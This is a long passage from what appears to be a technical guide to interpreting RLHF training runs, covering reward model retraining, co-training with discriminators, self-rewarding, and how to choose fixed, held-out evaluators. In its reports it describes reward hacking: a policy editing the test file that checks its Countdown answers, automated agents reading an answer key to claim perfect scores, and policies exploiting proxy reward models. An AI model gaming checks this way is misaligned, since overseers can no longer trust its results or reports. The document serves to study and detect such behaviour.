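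The team trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the starting model. They trained the other on the same number of comparisons, split evenly between the starting model, best-of-n sampling with an early reward model, and policies trained in the weekly rounds. They then trained one policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model.

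This result agrees with the equal-sized comparison in Wolf and colleagues, and here people made the final judgments. It doesn't show how much the weekly policies contributed, since they supplied only a third of the mixture. The pool of crowdworkers also changed over the project, and the team thought the pool's quality had probably improved, so some of the benefit could come from better labels or more interesting conversations.

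The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the starting model but only 67% accurate on those from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues thought the weekly policies' comparisons were harder, which is plausible because the reward model had trained on all three kinds of data. However, only 22,000 of its 118,000 helpfulness comparisons came from the weekly policies, so it also had less training on them. At Meta, the newest reward model was about equally accurate on old and new batches.

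Retraining also didn't make the reward model's scores match human preferences. The team converted both into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, with one reward model point worth about 174 Elo points. During the final run, the reward model predicted a much larger improvement than crowdworkers reported.

Part of that gap came from a difference between the training and test conversations, not from overoptimization. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of an existing conversation, but in the human tests, the competing models had also written the earlier replies. When the team scored these test conversations with the reward model, a significant part of the gap disappeared. Using only the reward model's choice of winner, instead of its scores, made little further difference.

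Adding up gains can also exaggerate progress. If one model beats a second by 2 points and the second beats a third by 2, the gains add up to a 4-point lead for the first over the third, which corresponds to winning about 98% of the time. People might prefer the first model less often. The remaining gap could come from this effect, from errors that the policy had learned to exploit, or from both.

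### Evidence from larger models

There seems to be no published study that repeats Wolf and colleagues' experiment with much larger models, collects new labels in every round, and tracks gold reward against KL throughout.

The closest study is *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which used policies with up to 6.9 billion parameters and a gold model with 8 billion. It retrained the reward model without new labels by reweighting the original comparisons in favour of responses that the current policy was more likely to generate. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries.

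| Policy | Fixed reward model | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

The gains are large, but much of them may come from the KL penalty, because the method also moved the penalty's reference to the latest policy at every stage. In a separate test with one seed per method, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. Almost two thirds of the gain therefore appeared without any change to the reward model.

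The reweighting was also very mild, because the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable. A pair of responses that had become a billion times less likely under the current policy kept about 98% of its weight. The remaining gain of 4.2 points may be real, but one run per method is weak evidence. In the three-seed experiment with Pythia 1B, results for PPO and the full method had a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 points across seeds.

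The same paper reports a rare test of how often to retrain. Retraining after every 100,000 samples gave more gold reward at a given KL than retraining after every 50,000 or 25,000. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts the opposite. Each retraining also reset the critic, which then needed time to learn. The researchers suspect that this made short rounds inefficient, and without new labels each retraining had less benefit anyway.

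Asghari and colleagues collected new choices throughout training, using Google's Gemma models and simulated human labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000. The method also included a better way to choose which responses to compare and a small bonus added to each training signal, so updating the reward model can't alone explain the tenfold reduction in labels. We also can't infer from that reduction how far a policy can move before gold reward peaks.

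### When retraining reinforces an error

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relate repeated retraining to a known theorem, which guarantees that the reward model eventually settles if small changes in it cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. They point out that PPO doesn't generally meet this condition, since a small change in the scores can lead to a very different policy.

Even if the reward model settles, it may settle on the wrong scores. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* demonstrates this in a ten-dimensional toy task with a known true reward. The researchers updated the reward model 4,000 times using true scores for the policy's recent outputs. The policy first moved towards the best solution, then drifted away from it. The drift was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. A larger reward model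 could make ordinary retraining work much better.

Even with correct labels, a reward model that is too small can fit the policy's latest outputs only by getting others wrong. The policy can then move towards the new errors. Pooling old data with new limits how much the reward model forgets, but it can't make up for the model's small size.

The paper's proposed remedy adjusts the policy's reward for its effect on the next reward model. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the remedy beat ordinary retraining in 54.6% of comparisons, excluding ties. A version that used the simulated labeller's preferences when choosing responses won 63.2%. Both figures compare two kinds of retraining, so we can't use them to judge whether ordinary retraining was better or worse than a fixed reward model.

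The adjustment relies on a calculation that is also useful for diagnosis. Suppose a reward model gives a response the score r, its true value is U, and the model takes one small training step towards U. The score then changes by roughly

−(learning rate) × (r − U) × (squared size of the score's gradient)

The last factor can't be negative, so a falling score suggests that the old reward model had overrated the response. In a real run, other training examples also move the score, and the reward model's zero point can shift. A team can reduce the effect of that shift by tracking the score gap between a policy response and a stored response to the same prompt. The policy responses whose lead over the stored response shrinks most after retraining are good to read first.

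## Reading runs in which policy and reward model are updated together

When a team retrains the reward model in rounds, each version stays fixed long enough to compare two policies under it. In co-training, the reward model may change at every step, and the meaning of a flat or falling reward depends on what the reward model is learning from. In some runs it learns from answers labelled correct or incorrect. In others it learns to distinguish the policy's responses from a set of reference responses, without anyone labelling responses as good or bad.

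### Correcting the reward model with labelled answers

Cooper, the method of Hong and colleagues, belongs to the first kind. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each mathematics question in the batch.
2. The reward model reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for correctness.
3. GRPO updates the policy with those scores.
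4. A rule-based checker called Math-Verify picks out an answer it accepts as correct, and a second language model rewrites that answer so that it ends in a wrong result.
5. The reward model takes an update that widens the gap between the two versions.

The policy learns before the reward model does, so a new trick earns reward for at least one step before any correction.

The checker supplies only the correct examples because its rejections are unreliable. In a test on 1,098 answers, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, but so were 204 of the 738 it rejected. It often rejected correct answers because it couldn't parse their format. If the team had used rejected answers as wrong examples, the reward model would have learned to penalise unusual formatting.

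Corrections like these can keep the reward curve flat while the policy improves. Suppose the policy gets 40% of questions right, and the reward model gives right answers a reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. Later the policy gets 60% right, and the corrected reward model gives right answers 0.75 and wrong ones 0.10. The average reward is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.49, almost unchanged even though accuracy has risen by 20 percentage points.

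The level of the curve can also drift, because the pairwise loss in step 5 doesn't fix the reward model's zero point. Cooper's reward is σ(R), where R is the reward model's raw output. If a right answer has R = 2 and a wrong one has R = −2, their rewards are 0.88 and 0.12, which average 0.50. If both raw outputs fall by 2, the loss stays the same, but the rewards become 0.50 and 0.02, which average 0.26. A reward of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that half the answers are right. Plotting the checker's pass rate on the same batch, or the scores of a few anchor answers, would expose this drift.

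### What happened in the Cooper experiment

Hong and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 10,000 mathematics questions. They compared three rewards: the rule-based checker alone, the reward model left fixed, and the same reward model co-trained with the policy. They tested the trained models on five benchmarks with known answers, none of which was used to compute rewards during training.

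With the fixed reward model, the Qwen run looked normal until about step 120. Then the training reward rose sharply to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, dropped from about 58% to below 52%. Its accuracy in the final results was 29.7%. With co-training, accuracy rose to 58.05% even though the reward stayed near 0.5 throughout, so choosing the run with the higher reward would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

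| Reward for the Qwen policy | MATH500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.63% | 54.57% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.55% | 57.48% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70% | 29.17% |
| Co-trained reward model | 58.05% | 58.02% |

Two of these averages differ from the printed ones. The paper gives 38.91% for the fixed reward model, but the five scores in that row (30.78, 72.04, 29.70, 1.43 and 11.89) average 29.17%. It also gives 54.93% for the untrained model, whose scores average 54.57%. The collapse was therefore about 25 points instead of the reported 16. The Llama averages are correct, and there training with the fixed reward model lowered the policy's average from 38.50% to 24.80%.

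The evidence that co-training prevented a collapse is strong, since the effect was very large and appeared in both models, but the evidence that it beats the checker is much weaker. The gain is 0.54 points for Qwen (58.02% against 57.48%) and 0.50 for Llama, and the results include no measure of variation across training seeds. On MATH500 the difference is two or three problems. When Cooper's rewards were rounded to 0 or 1, like the checker's, the Qwen average was 57.86% and the MATH500 score fell slightly below the checker's.

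Cooper also had the checker's labels at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether co-training would prevent a collapse without a reliable source of correct examples. Before it collapsed, the fixed run reached about the same MATH500 accuracy as the co-trained run had at the end, so a team that watched held-out accuracy and stopped in time could have kept most of that accuracy.

The co-trained reward model's accuracy stayed at about 89.7% on VerifyBench, the fixed benchmark mentioned earlier, but this doesn't show how accurately it judged the current policy's answers. The fixed reward model scored almost as well on VerifyBench, yet by the end of its run it gave nearly every answer close to full marks. If the policy was right as rarely on the training questions as on MATH500, the fixed reward model was by then judging only about 30% of the policy's answers correctly. Measuring the co-trained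 model's accuracy on its own policy's answers would require new labels, preferably from a checker that recognises correct answers better than Math-Verify does.

### When a discriminator supplies the reward

The second mechanism needs only reference responses, such as human-written stories or known answers. A discriminator estimates the probability that a response came from the references, and the policy receives that probability as its reward. The discriminator then trains on a mixture of references and new policy responses, and the cycle repeats.

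For a given prompt, let ρ(y) be the probability of response y among the references and π(y) its probability under the policy. If the two sources supply equal numbers of examples, the best possible discriminator gives

D(y) = ρ(y) / (ρ(y) + π(y))

A response that the policy overuses gets less than 0.5, and one that it underuses gets more. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, work out the policy's average reward under this discriminator:

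average reward = ½ − ¼ · Σ (ρ(y) − π(y))² / (ρ(y) + π(y))

As long as the discriminator keeps up with the policy, the average reward reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the policy matches the references exactly. A successful run should therefore level off at 0.5. An average above 0.5 usually means the discriminator has fallen behind.

For an example, take references split evenly between two styles, A and B, and a policy that starts with 90% A.

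| Policy | Discriminator | Average reward | Discriminator loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | Best for this policy | 0.405 | 0.591 |
| 60% A, 40% B | Unchanged from the row above | 0.548 | 0.794 |
| 60% A, 40% B | Best for this policy | 0.495 | 0.688 |

The policy improves between the first two rows, and the reward goes up. The reward then falls between the last two rows, where only the discriminator changes. The loss in the last column is the average of −log D for references and −log(1 − D) for policy responses. It ends higher than it began because a better policy's responses are harder to tell from the references.

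Some runs multiply the discriminator's score by another reward. Damani and colleagues give a response its discriminator score only if it passes a program's check, and zero otherwise. The average reward is the pass rate times the average score of the passing responses. Because a pass rate of 40% with an average score of 0.45 gives the same average reward (0.18) as a pass rate of 60% with an average score of 0.30, the two factors belong on separate plots.

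### Two explanations for a loss near 0.693

A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. That output is correct if the policy matches the references, but a discriminator that is too small, undertrained or stuck also produces it. The loss curve looks the same in both cases.

A fresh discriminator can distinguish between the two explanations. The procedure below follows from the definitions, but none of the co-training studies described here reports running it.

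The team freezes a policy checkpoint, samples a few thousand responses, and collects references for the same prompts. It splits the prompts into a training set and a test set so that the discriminator can't succeed by memorising. Then it trains a new discriminator from scratch on the training set until its loss on held-back examples stops improving, and measures loss and accuracy on the test set. With 2,000 test examples, the sampling error on an accuracy of 50% is about one percentage point. Using a larger discriminator than the one in the run makes the test stricter.

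| Loss of the run's discriminator | Test loss of the fresh discriminator | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.693 | Near 0.693 | The policy matches the references, as far as this model can tell |
| Near 0.693 | Clearly lower | The run's discriminator is weak or out of date |
| Clearly lower | Clearly lower | The policy still differs from the references |
| Clearly lower | Near 0.693 | The run's discriminator has memorised examples, or the log is misleading |

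As a control for the first row, the team should run the same procedure on responses from the initial policy, which ought to be easy to distinguish from the references. If the fresh discriminator fails there too, its failure on the later checkpoint is uninformative.

Logging conventions can also change the logged values. Damani and colleagues add the losses for references and policy responses instead of averaging them, so a match gives 1.386 in their formula. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, average the loss over eight gradient steps. They note that this makes the logged loss lower, and the accuracy higher, than if they had recorded both before each step.

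A match also covers only the discriminator's input. In the music study, that input includes the chords but not the melody they accompany, so the chords could look realistic and still clash with the melody.

### Adversarial runs with known answers

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check on discriminator rewards, because three of its tasks have exact answers that the training never used. The policy multiplied four-digit numbers, combined three or four numbers to reach a target (a game called Countdown), or worked out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The discriminator, which the paper calls a judge, saw only the final answer, not the reasoning. Programs that check the answers served as the fixed evaluators.

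| Task | Trained on the program's reward | Small discriminator | Largest discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (accuracy) | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| Countdown (score) | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Molecular formulas (accuracy) | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 |

In multiplication, the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy's accuracy rose, which is what the theory predicts for a good match. In Countdown, the discriminator's accuracy stayed above chance even in successful runs. Many different expressions can reach the same target, so the discriminator can still recognise the policy's answers when they are correct. Discriminator accuracy that stays above chance therefore doesn't prove that the policy is bad.

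The discriminator's size mattered a lot. Small discriminators levelled off or got worse in Countdown, while the 32-billion-parameter discriminator kept helping a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

For multiplication and Countdown, the lead over the program's reward is within the margin of error. Bou and colleagues also trained the discriminator runs for longer and reported each run's best score on the evaluation questions, which favours noisy curves. Nobody could choose a checkpoint that way in a real task without answers. The discriminator also had help beyond the references, because its Countdown prompt spelled out the rules of a valid solution and its multiplication prompt described the references as exact products.

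Damani and colleagues used a version of Countdown in which the policy can cheat by editing the test file that checks its answer. The proxy reward runs the policy's copy of the test, and the gold reward runs the original. When trained on the proxy alone, the policy edited the test in more than 96% of cases instead of doing the arithmetic, and a KL penalty didn't stop it. With the discriminator added, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell back to almost zero, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

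They suspect that the discriminator learned to recognise the edited tests once they became common. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Cheating also appeared in 10% of the reference solutions, so a policy that matched them would cheat at that rate, whereas the trained policy cheated only about 1% of the time. At that rate, an optimal discriminator would score cheating at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91 and push the policy back towards cheating. The real discriminator was evidently some way short of optimal, which was fortunate in this case.

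In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer a reward from experts' worked solutions. In some of their runs on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the reward rose or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50% without any lasting gain in correct answers. They advise reading all three curves together and trusting the reward and discriminator curves only if correct answers also increase.

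Their discriminator's accuracy needs particular caution because both classes mix expert and policy solutions. The positive class contains expert solutions and any policy solutions that reach the expert's answer. The negative class contains the policy's other solutions and expert solutions with errors inserted. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the discriminator can't tell good reasoning from bad, so it wouldn't show that the policy matches the expert.

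Accuracy depended heavily on both the labels and the frequency of the rewards. A 3-billion-parameter model answered 31% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly with labeling by source alone, and 56% with labeling by answer agreement. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8% with one score per solution and 38.4% with a score for every token. A reward model that has failed as a training signal can still rank a policy's responses usefully. When the team used the per-token reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions from its own policy, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 55.7%.

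### Adversarial runs without a gold reward

Discriminators are appealing largely because they work where no program can check the answer. Those settings have no gold reward, and the evaluators measure resemblance, variety or preference.

Bou and colleagues asked a policy to write an abstract for a research paper without naming a field, though all the references were biomedical. They compared a co-trained discriminator with a frozen judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They told the judge that the real abstracts were biomedical. Under the frozen judge the reward climbed steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which is not a biomedical topic. Under the co-trained discriminator nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety dipped and then recovered.

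The contrast is striking, but the two judges also differed in how they scored abstracts. The frozen judge compared pairs of abstracts and gave a reward of 0 or 1, while the co-trained discriminator scored single abstracts on a continuous scale. A fairer comparison would freeze a copy of that discriminator partway through training.

In the largest experiment, the policy wrote grant abstracts from a title alone. Five language models and a group of biomedical researchers were each shown a real abstract next to a generated one and asked to pick out the fake. The researchers chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for abstracts the policy wrote before training. The language models chose wrongly about 35% of the time, up from 4% or less. These error rates measure how convincing the generated abstracts look. They aren't evidence of good science, since some of the abstracts cite preliminary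 results that don't exist.

For story writing, Damani and colleagues used one language model's preferences multiplied by the discriminator's score as the reward, and evaluated the stories with a different, stronger model. The share of stories preferred to a human-written one rose from 2% to 22%. Training on preferences alone did slightly better on that measure, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's response length swung up and down. Giving it short summaries instead made training steadier. Large swings in response length are an easily monitored warning that a discriminator is relying on a shallow cue.

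Wu and colleagues trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody. Fixed reward models scored how well the chords fitted, and policies trained on those scores alone fell back on a few safe chords. Adding a discriminator raised a measure of variety from 20.9 to 25.5 on test melodies, averaged over three training runs, and raised the share of melody notes that belonged to the current chord from 47.7% to 49.7%. Both measures also improved on a collection of tunes kept out of training. The variety measure isn't fully independent, because it uses part of one of the reward models. Twelve musicians preferred the new system to an older one because it adapted faster and gave them more control, but the systems differed in other ways, so these ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

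### Cycling, forgetting and stabilisers

In the earlier example with styles A and B, the first discriminator scores B at 0.833. A policy that takes large steps may switch entirely to B and average 0.833. The next discriminator learns that B is overused and scores it at 0.333, so the policy switches back to A. In this pattern, called cycling, reward rises and falls but the policy doesn't improve. Forgetting makes cycling worse, because a discriminator trained only on recent responses may fail to detect an old trick when the policy returns to it.

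Cycling and healthy progress both produce a sawtooth reward curve. In healthy progress, each rise comes from the policy exploiting a new weakness in the discriminator, which the discriminator then corrects. Bou and colleagues saw sawtooth curves in both of their writing tasks and tracked the discriminator's accuracy on current and stored responses separately to tell the two cases apart. For the grant abstracts, accuracy on current responses repeatedly dropped and recovered while accuracy on stored responses stayed high, so the discriminator could still detect earlier exploits. If progress is healthy, scores from an evaluator outside the training loop should also rise from one peak to the next.

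The co-training studies used several devices to steady the process.

| Study | Warm-up | Stored responses | When the reward model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | None | None | Every step, if a valid pair exists |
| Bou and colleagues | Before conditional updates begin | Last 500 batches (grant abstracts only) | Only if recent accuracy is below a limit, usually 75%, with a forced update after too many skips |
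| Damani and colleagues | 20 steps | Half recent, half from the whole run | Only if accuracy is below 80% |
| Fanconi and colleagues | 250 steps | Last 50 batches | Three times per policy update |
| Wu and colleagues | 200 steps at one update per five policy updates | None | Only if the discriminator's average reward is above 1.0 |

Each device also changes what the curves mean. Conditional updates keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy, but they can also hold its accuracy near the limit, so an accuracy curve that hovers around 75% may reflect the setting more than the policy. While the discriminator is frozen, its reward is fixed, and any lasting rise comes from the policy. In the music study, the discriminator updated only 27 times in the last 800 policy updates, which leaves long stretches that can be read like a run with a fixed reward. Marking the discriminator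 updates on the plot makes those stretches visible.

Wu and colleagues use −log(1 − D) as the reward instead of D, so the reward for a perfect match is 0.693, not 0.5. Their limit of 1.0 corresponds to D ≈ 0.63, so they don't update the discriminator until D is clearly above 0.5 on the policy's samples.

Stored responses shift the target values too. In the grant experiment, a full batch for the discriminator held 1,024 current responses, 512 stored ones and 1,536 references. Suppose the current policy matched the references perfectly and the stored responses were all easy to spot. References would make up 1,536 of the remaining 2,560 examples, so the best discriminator would output 0.6 for each of these. The policy's reward would then be 0.6, and the discriminator's loss would be 0.56. A reader who expects 0.5 and 0.693 would wrongly conclude that the policy was still easy to recognise. Training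 a fresh discriminator without stored responses solves this problem. Logging the loss on current responses and an equal number of references doesn't fully solve it, because the original discriminator's outputs have already shifted.

That experiment also used two copies of the discriminator. The first was trained, and the second, a moving average of the first, supplied the rewards. With an averaging rate of 0.995, the second trails the first by about 200 updates. So the reward and the discriminator's training loss come from different models, and a jump in one may not show up in the other for some time.

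Fanconi and colleagues also clipped extreme rewards and tested the effect of clipping separately. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% across the settings, and no clipping tied for the best result. They concluded that clipping was a minor choice.

### Models that judge their own responses

In some methods the policy is its own reward model. Every policy update then changes the reward model too, so neither can be frozen during the run while the other trains.

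In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple case in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. The average reward over the policy's own responses then equals the negative of the policy's entropy, so a rising reward curve means the responses are becoming less varied, whether or not they are getting better.

Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. With a KL penalty of λ = 1 towards the latest policy, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1.

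| Round | Probability of the right answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | −0.67 |
| 1 | 31% | −0.62 |
| 2 | 16% | −0.45 |

Had the right answer started at 60%, the reward curve would have been identical and accuracy would have risen.

Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated rounds overcome a poor start. But they count a round as a failure when the policy gives its most likely response a probability of one half or less, so the guarantee concerns consistency. Because the theory has no gold reward, a policy that is consistently wrong also satisfies the guarantee. Kimi K2's self-judging model is less prone to this problem because its team keeps correcting the judge with results from tasks that a program can check.

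To make such a run readable, the team can save a copy of the model at the start and use it to score every later checkpoint. The scale then stays fixed, so a rise in the score must come from the responses. However, the saved copy still has the blind spots the policy started with, and the policy may have learned to exploit them.

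## Choosing evaluators that stay fixed or held out

When a policy and its reward model learn together, both can drift into the same mistake without it showing in the training log. A team therefore needs at least one evaluator outside the training loop. Its parameters, prompt and settings should stay fixed during the run, and it should be held out, meaning that it neither supplies the training reward nor shares training labels with the reward model.

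An evaluator can be fixed or held out without being both. The first reward model of an iterated run stays fixed once the team has saved it, but the policy has trained against it, so higher scores from it aren't evidence that the policy improved. A second reward model that the team retrains every round on separate labels is held out, but its scale can change each time, so its scores from different rounds don't belong on one curve.

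### What to freeze before the run

The evaluation prompts should not overlap with the prompts used to train the policy or the reward model. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small mathematics policy and removed every training problem whose text matched an evaluation problem. Eight of their 500 evaluation problems still appeared in the data they had used to calibrate the reward. They repeated the analysis without those eight, and the result barely changed.

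Sampling settings can matter as much as training. In *MEND*, Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to score well on PickScore, a learned predictor of human preference. They evaluated the generator at two values of guidance, which controls how strongly it follows the prompt.

| Guidance | PickScore before training | PickScore after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.58 | 24.03 | 3.45 |
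| 4.5 | 22.35 | 23.70 | 1.35 |

The measured gain is two and a half times as large at one setting as at the other. For a language model, the equivalent settings are the temperature, the system prompt, the number of responses per prompt and the length limit. The length limit can distort the results even if nobody changes it. Agnihotri and Kapoor cut off responses at 3,072 tokens. Their best policy learned to write longer solutions, and the share of unfinished ones on a set of competition problems rose from 37% to 62%. A team should set a high limit and log the share of responses that reach it.

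The same checkpoint can score differently under identical settings. Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated one twice and got 74.85% and then 73.90%, because their software did not process requests reproducibly. Saving the responses avoids this problem, since any later evaluator can score the same text.

The team should also save baseline responses from the initial policy and a stronger model, every reward model version with its prompt template and normalising constants, and regular policy checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, 40 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter policy take up 640 gigabytes. Saved responses take far less space, but without the checkpoints the team can't test an old policy on new prompts.

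### Five kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger frozen reward model | Tricks that fool a smaller reward model | Errors it shares with the proxy | One model pass per response |
| Reward model trained on disjoint labels | Tricks that depend on one particular set of labels | Biases common to all the labellers or to the base model | A share of the labels, plus training |
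| Frozen language-model judge | Faults that its prompt describes | Mistakes it would make itself | Usually cents or less per comparison |
| Answer key or tests | Wrong answers | Poor reasoning, tone, or anything the key doesn't cover | Cheap to run, expensive to build |
| Blind human comparison | Whatever readers notice and care about | Errors beyond the readers' knowledge | Minutes of paid time per comparison |

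A larger frozen reward model is the easiest evaluator to run often. It fails when the policy writes responses unlike those the evaluator was trained on, and it can share the proxy's biases, as with the gold models described earlier.

Language-model judges are flexible and cheap. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, priced a strong judge at $0.00156 per call, for about 600 input tokens and 30 output tokens. At that price, 2,500 calls for each of 40 checkpoints would cost $156, and longer responses would cost more. The order of the options can sway a judge, so it should see each question in both orders. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's tests, an ordinary judge lost 5.4 points of accuracy on one benchmark and 8.8 on another without this correction.

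A judge's prompt can also overfit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement was 51.9%. The prompt should therefore be final before anyone measures how well the judge agrees with people.

Checking against an answer key gives the clearest results, provided the policy can't reach the key. In the same paper, some of the automated agents found and read the key. Their reported scores were 100% on all six test suites, while honest runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The key belongs on a system that the policy's tools can't access.

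Human comparison comes closest to the aim of RLHF, but raters tire, disagree, and can reward length or confidence. They should see the two responses in random order, without knowing which checkpoint wrote each one. Small clues, such as response time, can break the blinding. When Bai and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a slower one that wrote several responses and picked the best, they held back the faster response until both were ready, so that the delay would not influence the raters' choice.

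### Splitting the preference data in half

Bai and colleagues also tested building a held-out evaluator from existing labels. They split their comparison data into two equal halves and trained separate reward models on each, called the train and test preference models. They trained policies using only the train models and scored them throughout with the test models, much as one uses a validation set in ordinary training.

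The policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter train model, and in the other, each trained against a train model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes scored every policy, which gave 49 combinations per set.

In every case the train and test scores agreed closely at first and then diverged, with the test score lower. In the run the paper highlights, the gap opened after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the train model. They also concluded that larger preference models are more robust. In support of this, policies trained against small models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

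Bai and colleagues also found that scores rose more steeply from small policies to large ones when the test model was larger. This evidence is weaker because they gave the test models a common zero but not a common scale, so a model whose scores spread more widely would also show a steeper rise.

They warned that the experiment wasn't conclusive, because the two models might fail in the same way. To see why, write each model's score, on a common scale, as the sum of the response's true quality, an error that both models share, and an error of its own. Subtracting one score from the other leaves

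train score − test score = train model's own error − test model's own error

Quality and shared error both cancel in the gap between the two models' scores. A widening gap is therefore good evidence of exploitation, but the gap can be zero however large the shared error is. Here the two models had a lot in common, including their labellers, type of base model and source of responses.

The figure of 150,000 samples shouldn't be used as a general stopping point, because the policies in this experiment had little room for tricks such as padding. They could write at most 32 tokens per response, compared with 128 in the team's other runs.

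Splitting the data evenly leaves each reward model with half as many comparisons, and a proxy trained on less data is easier to exploit. A team that retrains in rounds can reduce this problem by holding out a smaller share. It should assign each prompt permanently to one side of the split, so that no comparison moves to the other side as the datasets grow.

### Estimating shared error

Evaluators can share errors through their labels, their base model or their prompts. If the language model that labelled the proxy's training data also judges the policy, the policy has already been trained on that model's preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built from the same pretrained model tend to overrate the same responses. And if neither reward model was trained on long conversations, both give unreliable scores when the policy starts to produce them.

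It also matters how closely the judge is related to the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. A judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would make the same mistake itself. If the inflation is constant, it cancels out when a team compares two checkpoints. But if training moves the policy towards answers that the judge gets wrong, the inflation grows during the run and looks like progress.

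A human-labelled sample can measure how much error two evaluators share. Suppose people pick the better response in each of 500 pairs, with one response from the initial policy and the other from a late checkpoint. The proxy disagrees with the human labels on 150 pairs (30%), the held-out evaluator on 125 (25%), and both on 90 (18%). If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of pairs.

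Of the proxy's 150 errors, the held-out evaluator repeats 90 and catches 60. It therefore catches 40% of them, when an independent evaluator with the same accuracy would catch 75%. The correlation between the errors is

φ = (0.18 − 0.30 × 0.25) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.53

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this correlation to work out how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

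effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · average φ)

The panel's nine language models, from seven families, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. On another dataset, the best member was clearly more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% compared with 77.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

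Kohli's task was very different from judging a policy's responses, so the exact numbers may not carry over. The method still applies, but a mistaken human label makes two correct evaluators look wrong on the same item, which exaggerates φ. Kohli largely avoided this problem by using 100 labels per item, and a small team can reduce it by collecting three or five per item.

Evaluators from different providers or with different architectures can still make the same mistakes, so *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring their shared error on responses that the optimised policy can reach. Two evaluators whose errors are unrelated on the initial policy's responses may make the same errors on responses from late in training. Comparing evaluators can't reveal an error that they all make, so some of the labels have to come from people or an answer key.

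### Checking a reward against an answer key it never sees

A November 2026 study by Agnihotri and Kapoor shows how to use an answer key as a held-out evaluator throughout a run. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy using rewards from a 26-billion-parameter model, which took a problem and a response and estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. They adjusted these probabilities once, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and then froze the reward model.

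At each of the 100 training steps, the team also checked all 256 of the policy's responses against the answer key. They logged the results with zero weight in the reward, so they could compare the reward with actual correctness on 25,600 responses.

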